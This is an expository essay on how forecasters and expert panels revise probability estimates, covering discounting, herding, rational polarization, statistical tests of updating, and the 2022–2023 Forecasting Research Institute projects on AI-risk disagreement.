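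In both experiments, though, supporters and opponents already differed before they arrived, and they may always have interpreted this kind of evidence differently, whatever they believed at the time. Darley and Gross avoided this problem in 1983 by telling some students that a nine-year-old girl came from a well-off family and others that the same girl came from a poor one. Students who estimated her reading level straight away put it at grade 4.29 on average if they thought she was well-off and 3.90 if they thought she was poor. Among students who first watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success, the averages were 4.67 and 3.71, a gap more than twice as large.

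### Other people's evidence and one's own

Panelists may discount some people's evidence more than others'. The most common form is egocentric discounting, the term Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) use in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* for giving other people's opinions too little weight compared with one's own. According to *Seeking advice*, this is the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgments after advice. Averaging opinions usually gives better estimates than other strategies, but people often don't do it. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for other people's.

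The problem gets worse as panels get larger. Yaniv reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. If everyone's estimate is independent and equally good, two other people deserve a total weight of 67% and eight deserve 89%. A panelist who gives the others 30% in either case therefore underweights them much more in the larger group.

Researchers can't always say how much weight people should give to advice. *Context of advice* notes that giving expert advice the same weight as one's own opinion still counts as egocentric discounting, because experts are more accurate on average. Panels on AI risk have the same difficulty, since nobody knows for certain whose estimates deserve more weight.

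Egocentric discounting can be hard to notice when panelists make large revisions. In the earlier example, three panelists were all at 31% after running three independent tests. If each counts their own result in full and the other two at half weight, they will all move to 64%. That is a large revision, but still well short of the 88% that the evidence supports.

The opposite error is to discount one's own evidence by deferring too much to the group. When enough people do this, they copy each other and their private information never reaches anyone else, which is known as herding. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed how this can happen in a 1992 paper, using an example about two restaurants. Suppose 100 diners all lean slightly towards restaurant A before they receive any private information. Then 99 get a tip that B is better, and one gets an equally reliable tip that A is better. If that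 person chooses first, they pick A. The second diner realises that the first had a tip in favour of A, which cancels out their own, so they follow their initial lean and also pick A. The third learns nothing from the second diner's choice and faces the same decision. Everyone ends up at A, although almost all the evidence favoured B.

Each diner reasons correctly, but their choices don't reveal what they know. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in a 1997 laboratory experiment. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns a ball had come from. Each saw one private draw and heard everyone's earlier guesses. They often followed the earlier guesses against their own draw, and some groups settled on the wrong urn.

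Delphi panels have some protection against herding because panelists give their first answers privately, and a probability reveals more about someone's evidence than a choice between two options does. But herding can still occur in later rounds, and in any discussion where people speak in turn.

Herding is easy to mistake for open-mindedness. Suppose three panelists each start at 10%. Two have read a study with a likelihood ratio of 4 and say 31%, while the third has run a private test with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and says 3%. After seeing the others' answers, the third panelist moves to 31%, which gives the private test no weight.

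If the first two panelists read independent studies, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, and all three are right to say 31%. If they read the same study, the combined ratio is 1, and all three should say 10%. The final answers are the same whether the third panelist worked out that the others had independent evidence or just gave in. If the third panelist gave in, the panel has lost its only evidence against the hypothesis.

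A stubborn panel has its own problems, but its final answers still reflect the evidence. If the third panelist had stayed at 3%, an organiser would have seen the disagreement and could have asked about it. Organisers therefore have a good reason to keep the first-round answers and rationales even when the panel later agrees.

### Whether filtering is always a mistake

People can often reasonably interpret unclear evidence in light of what they already believe. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an ambiguous exam answer. If the student has understood the material well so far, the teacher can fairly assume they meant the right thing. But the teacher shouldn't then treat the higher mark as further evidence that the student is good, because the teacher's own opinion produced part of it. Similarly, a panelist who doubts that AI is dangerous can reasonably suspect that an alarming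 study is flawed. But they shouldn't then become more sceptical of the danger because they keep judging such studies to be flawed.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two perfect Bayesians can see the same evidence and update their beliefs in opposite directions. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite.

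Two people can reasonably update in opposite directions on the same evidence only if something besides the hypothesis affects what the evidence means, such as who is playing white in a chess game. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, and they agree on how likely it is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, they should update in the same direction. If they don't, at least one of them has made a mistake.

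Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty experiment. Suppose people think that researchers tend to find what most experts already believe. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob's beliefs are the reverse. A study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if most experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong.

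With these numbers, a study in favour of deterrence has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 for Alice, while a study against it has a ratio of only about 1/2. She is following Bayes' rule, even though she looks like someone who filters out unwelcome evidence. After one study of each kind, her credence rises to 88% and Bob's falls to 12%.

The people in the 1979 experiment may still not have been rational. Jern and colleagues say only that their explanation is plausible and that the data can't rule it out, since nobody asked the participants what they thought about researchers. Their explanation also doesn't show why, in some similar experiments, only people with strong opinions moved apart. Rational divergence seems possible but not typical. When Jern and colleagues filled in three suitable models with random probabilities, between 5% and 12% of trials produced divergence. *Rational Irrationality*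 applies the same kind of model to polarization over climate change.

Doubts about a source can work in a similar way. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model is dangerous, and a worried panelist thinks there is a 90% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that a certain laboratory is reliable. A reliable laboratory is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right 50% of the time. The laboratory reports that the model is dangerous. The report has the same likelihood ratio for both panelists, about 2.3, but it changes their opinions of the laboratory in opposite directions. The sceptic now puts the chance that it is reliable at only 26%, and the worried panelist puts it at 62%.

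The laboratory then reports on an unrelated question, and this second report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for the sceptic and 3 for the worried panelist. An organiser who saw only the panelists' responses to the second report might accuse the sceptic of discounting good evidence, although both panelists calculated correctly.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst objects to explanations of this kind. On standard Bayesian assumptions, your current opinion must equal the average of the opinions you expect to hold later. You can't rationally predict that you will become more confident, because you should then be more confident already. Different background beliefs like those Jern and colleagues describe don't change this.

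Two studies in favour of deterrence would take Alice to 96%, two against would take her to 54%, and one of each would take her to 88%. If she weights these by how likely she considers each outcome, the average is exactly 80%, her current opinion, as the rule requires. But if she knew in advance that the organisers always choose one study on each side, she would learn nothing from the mixture and should stay at 80%. Organisers of expert panels often balance the arguments on purpose, so a panelist who knows this has less excuse for becoming more confident.

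Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* extends the argument to politics, where people's opinions often shift in predictable directions. Dorst thinks this predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions. For a panel, the practical question is whether someone could have predicted the direction of a panelist's revision before seeing the evidence.

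Experiments suggest that when it is rational for people's beliefs to diverge, they may not diverge enough. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues asked 314 US adults which of two types of disease a patient had. One type was more common, and each type had a common and a rare variant. Two imperfect tests gave conflicting results. In one condition, the first result pointed to the common variant of the common type, and the second to the rare variant of the rare type. The second result was therefore more likely than the first to be wrong, and an ideal reasoner's confidence in the common type would have risen from 65% to 83%.

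In that condition, 45% of participants became more confident, compared with 31% in a control group. But average confidence in that condition didn't rise significantly more than in the control group. A model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at once matched participants' answers better than the ideal model did.

In a second study with 1,206 people, one of the possible answers would have meant higher taxes for half the participants. The prospect of higher taxes had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs. Their prior beliefs did depend on their politics, at least when the question was whether humans had polluted a lake or the soil. A disagreement that looks like filtering may therefore have existed before anyone saw the evidence.

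A newer experiment found an effect of personal stakes, but mostly in a minority of people. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) studied what people do when two models could explain the same observation. Participants saw a coloured ball and estimated the probability that it had come from urn X rather than urn Y. Each of two carts had its own pair of urns, and participants didn't know which cart the computer had used. The same colour could point to X in one cart and to Y in the other.

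The correct method is to work out the probability of X for each cart and average the two, giving more weight to the cart that makes the observed colour more likely. Suppose X and Y are equally likely. In the first cart, the chance of drawing purple is 80% from X and 40% from Y. In the second, it is 10% from X and 50% from Y. If the ball is purple, the chance of X is 67% for the first cart and 17% for the second. The first cart is twice as likely to produce a purple ball, so it gets twice the weight, and the average is 50%. Someone who uses only the better-fitting cart would say 67%.

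Qiao classified more than 60% of participants as averaging across the carts and about 17% as choosing the one that fitted best. The rest hardly updated their beliefs. In part of the experiment, participants earned more if the urn was X. This raised belief in X by 8.4 percentage points among those who chose a single cart, but by 0.5 points among those who averaged. A small bias can make someone who chooses one explanation switch to another, which may change their answer completely, whereas someone who averages would adjust the weights only slightly.

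The proportions are uncertain. The share who chose a single cart rose to about a third under a different statistical assumption about how noisy people's answers were. In a similar 2025 experiment by Aina and Schneider, which Qiao discusses, choosing the best-fitting model was the most common approach. Those participants could see what each model implied, which may have made it easier to pick one. Panelists who read two competing accounts of an AI incident are in much the same position. An organiser could ask them how probable each account is before asking what the incident implies about the risk.

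## Tests of whether revisions carry information

Organisers can test whether a panel's revisions look like learning, even if they don't know how far anyone should have moved. Some tests need only a long record of each panelist's probabilities. Others need feedback of known strength, or resolved questions. A panelist can pass some of these tests without reading the feedback, so organisers need to know what each test can detect.

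### Predicting the next revision

Dorst's objection to rational polarization relied on the martingale property, under which a rational forecaster's current probability equals the weighted average of the probabilities they might give next.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model can break into a company's network, and is waiting for the result of a hacking test. Capable models pass the test 80% of the time and other models 20%, so the panelist should expect a pass with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. A pass would raise the panelist's estimate to 30.8%, and a fail would lower it to 2.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, equals the original 10%.

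A panelist who halves the weight of all evidence would move to 18.2% or 5.3%, which averages 8.6%. A sceptic who halves the weight of only unwelcome evidence would move to 18.2% or 2.7%, which averages 6.7%. Anyone who knew about either habit could predict, before the result came in, that the estimate would fall on average. Both panelists fail the test in the same direction, so the test alone can't show whether someone is discounting all evidence or only unwelcome evidence.

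If forecasters use everything they know, their revisions should be unrelated to their earlier revisions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. He found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another. This would happen if forecasters received news that justified moving from 10% to 30% but stopped at 20% on the way. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions and concluded that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, sudden changes.

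A newer version of the test asks whether people move further towards the side they already favour:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × current probability + error

For a rational forecaster, β₁ is zero. If it is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. *Martingale Score* (2025) calls this belief entrenchment and measures it in language models by comparing a model's confidence at the start and end of its reasoning. The calculation doesn't require a correct answer, which makes it useful for questions about AI risk.

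But random error can easily hide entrenchment. The panel in the earlier example of regression to the mean would have a β₁ of −0.5, which looks like a strong tendency to overreact, even though nobody's view changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, points out that the same random error enters consecutive revisions with opposite signs.

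A revision also counts as predictable only if the panelist could have predicted it. Delphi panelists who start far above the median often lower their estimates after seeing it. An organiser who has read all the answers can predict this, but the panelists hadn't read them, so they may have updated correctly. But a well-known pessimist who already knew that colleagues gave lower estimates could have predicted the revision, and should have taken those estimates into account from the start.

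*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that people who only partly trust a sound source can also violate the martingale property. A panelist who wrongly thinks the hacking test is poor would violate the property in the same way as the discounter, even while following Bayes' rule.

The most serious problem with applying this test to AI risk is that the martingale property holds only on average over all possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of one within a fixed ten-year period is 18.3% at first, 16.6% after one quiet year and 14.9% after two. These downward revisions are both correct. The rare, large upward revisions that would balance them occur only if the catastrophe happens.

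A panel therefore has to forecast many unrelated questions. Adding panelists doesn't help much, because they all react to the same news. If an alarming study appears between two rounds, forty panelists may rationally raise their estimates, but their revisions are closer to one observation than to forty independent ones.

### Movement and uncertainty

Someone who keeps changing their mind should end up knowing more. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, made this precise with two quantities:

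movement = sum of (next probability − current probability)²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

For a Bayesian, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. For a single revision from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (2p − 1)(p − q). The panelist knows 2p − 1 before revising, and p − q averages zero by the martingale property.

The authors illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability that both will land heads.

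| Tosses | Chance | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails first | 1/2 | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and always ends at zero.

If movement exceeds uncertainty reduction over many questions, people are probably overreacting to evidence or neglecting their priors. If it falls short, they are probably discounting evidence or giving too much weight to what they already believe. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to about 593,000 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty reduction justified. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation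 of about 13 percentage points for someone at 50%. Excess movement also seems to be a fairly stable trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two halves of a year among the more active forecasters.

These volunteers seem to have made the opposite mistake to the forecasters Nordhaus studied, who moved too slowly, but Nordhaus used a different test. He checked whether revisions continue in the same direction, while the movement test checks whether they head towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. The volunteers were also paid for taking part, not for accuracy, and had less reason than professional economists to worry about looking inconsistent.

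Few expert panels produce enough movement for this test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. The five hypothetical panelists who estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe this century produced a total of only 0.0126, most of it from Gus, who went from 40% to 30%. They would have to answer about 240 questions like this to reach 3. Their uncertainty fell by 0.0488, nearly four times their movement. A gap like that over hundreds of questions would suggest that they were holding on to their existing views, but on one question it may only mean that the feedback was reassuring.

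Three rounds on a single unresolved question give the movement test almost no power. Numerical work by the same authors suggests that a Bayesian who starts at 50% would have a total movement above about 1.31 less than 5% of the time. A panelist who went from 50% to 0% and then to 100% would obviously have made a mistake, but their movement would be only 1.25, so the test wouldn't detect it. Even long records may not be enough. In simulations of a person who gave evidence 85% of its proper weight, with 100 signals per series, the test detected the error 63% of the time with 100 series but only 13% of the time with ten.

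The test also cannot detect errors in revisions that start from 50%, which always contribute zero because 2p − 1 is zero. It cannot distinguish someone who completely ignores a piece of evidence from someone who never received it. A panelist who never opens the feedback shows no movement and no uncertainty reduction, so the test has nothing to reject.

The test also doesn't separate discounting from confirmation bias, since there is too little movement in both cases. People who discount evidence end up less certain than they should be, while people with a strong confirmation bias eventually become too certain. Organisers can detect this difference only if they know how certain the evidence should have made people, which usually requires them to choose the evidence.

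### Evidence on both sides

Suppose a panelist starts at 20% and receives one finding, with a likelihood ratio of either 4 or 1/4. Augenblick and Rabin calculate the probability a person would reach under each of several habits of updating.

| Habit | After the unfavourable finding | After the favourable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 6% | 50% |
| Halves the weight of the evidence | 11% | 33% |
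| Halves the weight of the prior | 11% | 67% |
| Doubles the weight of the evidence | 1.5% | 80% |
| Doubles the weight of the prior | 1.5% | 20% |

After the unfavourable finding, someone who discounts evidence and someone who neglects their prior are both at 11%, so nobody could tell them apart. After the favourable finding, their estimates differ. The favourable finding also identifies anyone who doubles the weight of the prior, which is how the authors represent confirmation bias. That person stays at 20% when the evidence should have taken them to 50%.

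An organiser can give a random half of the panel one finding and the other half the opposite finding, or give everyone both in random order and collect an answer after each. Dividing a panelist's change in log-odds after a finding by the log of that finding's likelihood ratio gives the weight the panelist put on it. In the earlier example of a pass followed by a fail, the discounter would give both findings equal weight, while the sceptic would give them different weights.

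This works only if the two findings are equally strong, and a pass and a fail on the same test often aren't. If capable models pass 99% of the time and other models 50%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and a fail 1/50. A sceptic would then be right to update only a little on a pass and a lot on a fail.

Panelists therefore have to give likelihood ratios as well as probabilities before anyone knows the result, so that the organisers can compare each panelist's revision with the one their own likelihood ratio implies. This doesn't rule out all filtering, because a sceptic may choose a likelihood ratio that protects a favoured conclusion. But the sceptic can no longer dismiss the test as a bad one after seeing the result.

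### Feedback with no information in it

Evidence that is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithm of that ratio is zero, so the evidence should not change anyone's estimate, even if they discount evidence. If feedback of this kind systematically moves panelists' estimates, discounting does not explain the shift.

Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested this with 379 participants at the University of Siena. One group read about a series of thefts in a small town and estimated which of two suspects was guilty. They received ten clues, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. A clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of pointing to the innocent one and a 25% chance of naming neither. The participants knew these figures, so they could work out that a clue naming neither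 suspect was not evidence of who was guilty.

A second group read the same story, but in place of each useless clue they received a message saying there was no new information. A third group had to work out which of two urns a series of coloured balls came from, and white balls were the useless signals.

| Group | How often people revised after a useless signal | Average size of the change, in percentage points |
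|---|---|---|
| Story with useless clues | 76.3% | 14.2 |
| Urns with white balls | 63.6% | 10.3 |
| Story with "no information" messages | 61.7% | 5.1 |

Many people in the first group went back to exactly 50%, even if they had previously been confident that one suspect was guilty. Albertazzi and colleagues classified 37% of that group as following such a rule, compared with 22% of the urn group and 9% of the group that received the messages. The resets also seem to have been more than careless answers, because when the next useful clue arrived, people in the first and third groups updated roughly as if they had started from 50% rather than their earlier belief.

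Members of the group that received the messages still changed their answers most of the time, probably because they were using a slider and had a chance to reconsider. This group is essential for interpreting the results, because an organiser who ran only the version with useless clues would have attributed all the changes to the clues.

Panels that exchange long written rationales may have a similar problem, because the rationales often include vivid details that don't bear on the probability. But a panelist who starts at 1% on human extinction is unlikely to jump to 50%. In the experiment, 50% was the natural starting point, because there were two suspects and the researchers had chosen a story that seemed balanced between them.

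To run this test, a panel needs feedback that its members know to be uninformative. The computer-generated advice that Schultze and colleagues used wouldn't work, because participants thought it came from another person and had reason to take it seriously. It would be better to show members a second summary of a study they have already read and tell them it is the same study. Anyone who becomes more confident is counting the evidence twice. A comparison group could answer again without seeing the second summary.

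### Asking for a whole distribution

A panelist's estimate alone may not show how they reached it. Suppose three people are estimating the share of red balls in an urn, and at first consider every share equally likely. They see one red ball and one blue ball, and later one more red and three more blue. The first person follows Bayes' rule and now expects 37.5% of the balls to be red. The second forgets the first two balls and expects 33.3%. The third remembers them but counts each of the later balls twice, and also expects 33.3%.

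The second and third people give the same estimate for opposite reasons, but the third is more certain of it. The second person relies on only four balls, so the standard deviation of that person's distribution is about 18 percentage points. The third person behaves as if there had been ten balls and has a standard deviation of about 13 points. The correct standard deviation is 16 points.

Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, used this idea in an experiment with 88 participants. In each of 30 tasks, a computer chose one of 99 urns, each holding 100 balls, of which 1 to 99 were red. Participants saw one to three draws and reported a distribution with two sliders, one for the expected percentage of red balls and one for their uncertainty. They then saw three, five or seven more draws and reported another distribution. In half of the tasks, they earned more if the urn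 had more red balls, which allowed a test for wishful thinking.

The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which behave like running counts of red and blue balls. A Bayesian adds the number of new red balls to a and the number of new blue balls to b. The basic model allows for two errors:

new a − 1 = γ × new red balls + δ × (old a − 1)

A matching equation applies to b and the blue balls. A γ above 1 means the person gives too much weight to the new draws, and a δ below 1 means they give too little to what they believed before. Each answer gives two equations, where a point estimate would give one, so researchers can look for more biases with fewer questions.

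Gonzalez-Fernandez then added other biases to the model to see which original diagnoses would remain. When the model allowed for reactions to streaks, 52% of the diagnoses of overreaction to new evidence disappeared. Many of these participants may have been overreacting only when the last three balls were the same colour. This error, the hot-hand fallacy, was the most common in the experiment and affected about 65% of participants. Diagnoses of neglecting prior beliefs were much more robust and disappeared in only 1.9% of comparisons. Confirmation bias was rare, and under a stricter statistical threshold nobody showed it in the full model.

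A diagnosis that disappears under a more complicated model was not necessarily wrong, since the change of model also affects which results count as significant. But the experiment is a good reason to be suspicious when someone diagnoses a panelist's bias after testing for only one. It is weaker evidence of how common filtering is among experts, who may have spent years publicly defending their hypotheses, as few people have done for a hypothesis about an urn.

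Some panels already collect part of the data this test requires. Probabilistic Delphi studies and the IDEA protocol ask for ranges when the question is about a quantity, such as the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For this test, they would need to collect ranges before and after each piece of evidence, on a few dozen questions. They would also need evidence whose correct effect on the estimates is known, which is much harder to work out for reports on AI incidents than for counts of balls. The experiment's sliders allowed only distributions with one peak, so a panelist who thinks that AI progress will either stall or accelerate sharply couldn't express that view with them.

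### Accuracy once questions resolve

The most direct test is to wait for the outcome and check whether the revised answers were more accurate than the first ones. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

If panelists revise rationally, movement equals uncertainty reduction on average, so their Brier scores should fall by an average of the square of their revisions. A panel that typically moves by 10 percentage points should improve by about 0.01 per question. A smaller improvement means that some of the movement was noise or error.

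Luck makes such a small improvement hard to detect. For the panelist who starts at 10% and goes to 31% after a pass or 2.7% after a fail, the expected improvement is 0.015, but the score on any one question could improve by 0.33 or get worse by 0.14. The panel would need about 180 independent questions like this before the expected improvement was twice its standard error.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has come closest to supplying this kind of evidence on AI. Its 169 forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including some on AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts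 were about equally accurate overall.

That result compares two groups of people. To find out whether the discussion helped, the organisers would have to score each person's first and last forecasts separately. They would also need a comparison group that kept forecasting without discussion, because news arrived during the four months and would have improved people's forecasts anyway. Even then, better scores wouldn't prove that the arguments had persuaded anyone, because most people's scores would probably improve if everyone simply adopted the panel's average.

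Accuracy can't be used to test forecasts on the questions that matter most. A forecast about extinction by 2100 will not resolve for decades, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. The institute describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* how it looked for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts. But someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special skill at judging whether AI systems will escape human control.

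No AI-risk panel appears to have published results from any of the other five tests. Most panels would have struggled to run the first two because they ask for only two to four answers to each question. The designed experiments are more feasible. Murray and colleagues took a step toward one by planting false estimates in their review, but they tested only one expert, who gave no estimates before seeing the false ones.

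### A model from political psychology

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from the opposing sides to settle how to measure rigidity. They listed 44 measures from earlier research, and each side could object to any it considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

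The researchers then tried to make the evidence equally challenging for both sides. They wrote pairs of political statements, one friendly to the left and one to the right, and tested them on about 2,000 people. In one pair, the first statement said that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second said that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each participant in the main studies saw only one statement from a pair and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read supporting evidence, attributed to a university that both sides trusted about equally, and rated the statement again.

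Across two studies with 6,181 participants, 54% to 68% of people moved in the direction of the evidence on each topic, while 11% to 25% moved the other way. Liberals moved 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7 in the first study, compared with 14.7 and 12.8 in the second. People with more extreme views also moved less. All these differences were tiny. The researchers agreed on the numbers but acknowledged that each side could read them as support for its own theory.

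Organisers of a panel on AI risk could copy much of this. The worried and sceptical camps could agree in advance on a measure of updating and on matched findings, so that neither could later say the test had favoured the other. Someone outside both camps could analyse the data, as in the political study.

But Bowes and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the evidence. Each participant saw one supporting item per statement, so we can't tell how far anyone should have moved. A participant who believed everything they read would have counted as the least rigid. The study also had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence, so it's hard to tell how many of the people who moved the wrong way were just answering inconsistently.

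A panel could fix this by using findings of several strengths, including some with a likelihood ratio of 1, and fitting a line to the revisions:

change in log-odds = drift + w × ln(likelihood ratio)

The drift is how far people move when the evidence gives them no reason to, and w is the weight they put on evidence. The organisers would estimate w separately for findings that support a panelist's view and findings that oppose it. Two equal weights below 1 would point to discounting, and a lower weight on opposing findings would point to filtering. With a handful of findings, the organisers would probably learn more about the camps than about individual panelists, because only about a quarter of the variation in revisions in the political study came from differences between participants.

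## What happened when opposed AI-risk forecasters argued

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects in which people who disagreed about AI risk spent weeks or months exchanging arguments. Both times, the participants finished almost as far apart as they started. Some explanations imply that the forecasters reasoned badly, and others that they had little reason to change their forecasts.

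### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to forecast threats from AI, biology, climate change and nuclear war, over periods from less than three years to more than thirty. Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, but may have swapped the two totals, because the same post lists 88 superforecasters as answering the question on extinction from AI.

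*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers of a forecasting tournament brought superforecasters and experts together. Forecasters first answered alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged groups debated the questions again, and their members submitted new individual forecasts. Towards the end, teams also read summaries written by other teams. The tournament had 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

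Forecasters could win bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and for accurately predicting others' long-range forecasts. Neither bonus required them to change their own forecasts, so the bonuses rewarded persuading others but not being open to persuasion.

These are the final median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
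| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

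One expert wrote afterwards that they had convinced quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by raising considerations those people hadn't thought of and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions. A superforecaster who studied the results noticed that experts and superforecasters had ended somewhat closer together on AI risk, even though the superforecasters had grown more sceptical. The experts' estimates must therefore have fallen by more than the superforecasters' did.

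The same superforecaster pointed out that the panel converged much more on the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment. The AI experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million. The superforecaster, who had predicted $12 billion for 2030, wasn't sure whether the experts had learned something from the discussion or given up a good forecast under pressure from a larger group.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the tournament's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. It later used the language model Claude 4.5 to compare the journal article with the reviewers' suggestions. According to Claude's comparison, some changes might reflect the reviews, but the authors hadn't adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal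 acknowledged that Claude or the reviewers might be wrong. Still, more statistics would help readers assess the claim that "few minds changed". A confidence interval around each group's average revision would show whether the data rule out a modest shift, such as a halving of the odds, or just fail to detect one.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The follow-up project focused on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two camps of 11 people each. The sceptical camp had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, while the worried camp were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the worried experts, as did members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

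For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Camp | Median at the start | Median at the end | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Worried camp | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |

The gap between the medians narrowed by 20% in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried camp moved. In log-odds, the gap narrowed by only 8%, and the sceptics accounted for about two-fifths of the change. On that scale, each camp's median moved 3% to 5% of the way toward the other's. People in the advice experiments that Bailey and colleagues reviewed typically moved 30% to 50% of the way, though presumably few of them had spent years thinking about the question beforehand. If the two camps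 had treated each other as peers and met halfway in log-odds, both medians would have ended at about 1.8%.

Even the small movement that occurred may not have come from the debate. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Those three would presumably have lowered their estimates even if they had never met a sceptic. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since the organisers recruited the camps for their strong disagreement.

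The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), covers two studies and concludes that neither the AI experts nor the forecasters changed their long-term risk estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys. This makes it unlikely that the camps still disagreed because they had ignored or misunderstood each other. The summaries show that participants read the feedback, but they don't show how strong participants thought it was, since someone can explain an argument perfectly and still give it no weight.

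Small changes of view may also be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* drew on 29 scholars from 13 projects, all published or close to publication. One scholar said that people rarely change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Those scholars had new experimental results to respond to, while the forecasters mostly had each other's arguments.

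### More time or different experts

A simple explanation for the tournament's result is that participants didn't engage enough with the arguments. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many had never really encountered the case for extinction from AI, and couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

Some participants agree that the format got in the way. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one says that a first forecast on a pandemic question took about 90 minutes. Feedback from teammates, a dozen or so mostly anonymous users, often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning. Another participant says they had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a written comment thread.

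The adversarial collaboration fixed several of these problems by having one main question, video calls and participants who had agreed to work on their disagreement. The two camps' forecasts still barely changed. The sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the worried camp but changed their forecasts less on either scale. That comparison is weak evidence, because nobody assigned the hours at random. The worried participants may have needed less time because they already knew the subject, and the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that the sceptics were more conscientious. It also wonders whether people would update more if they spent time together in person.

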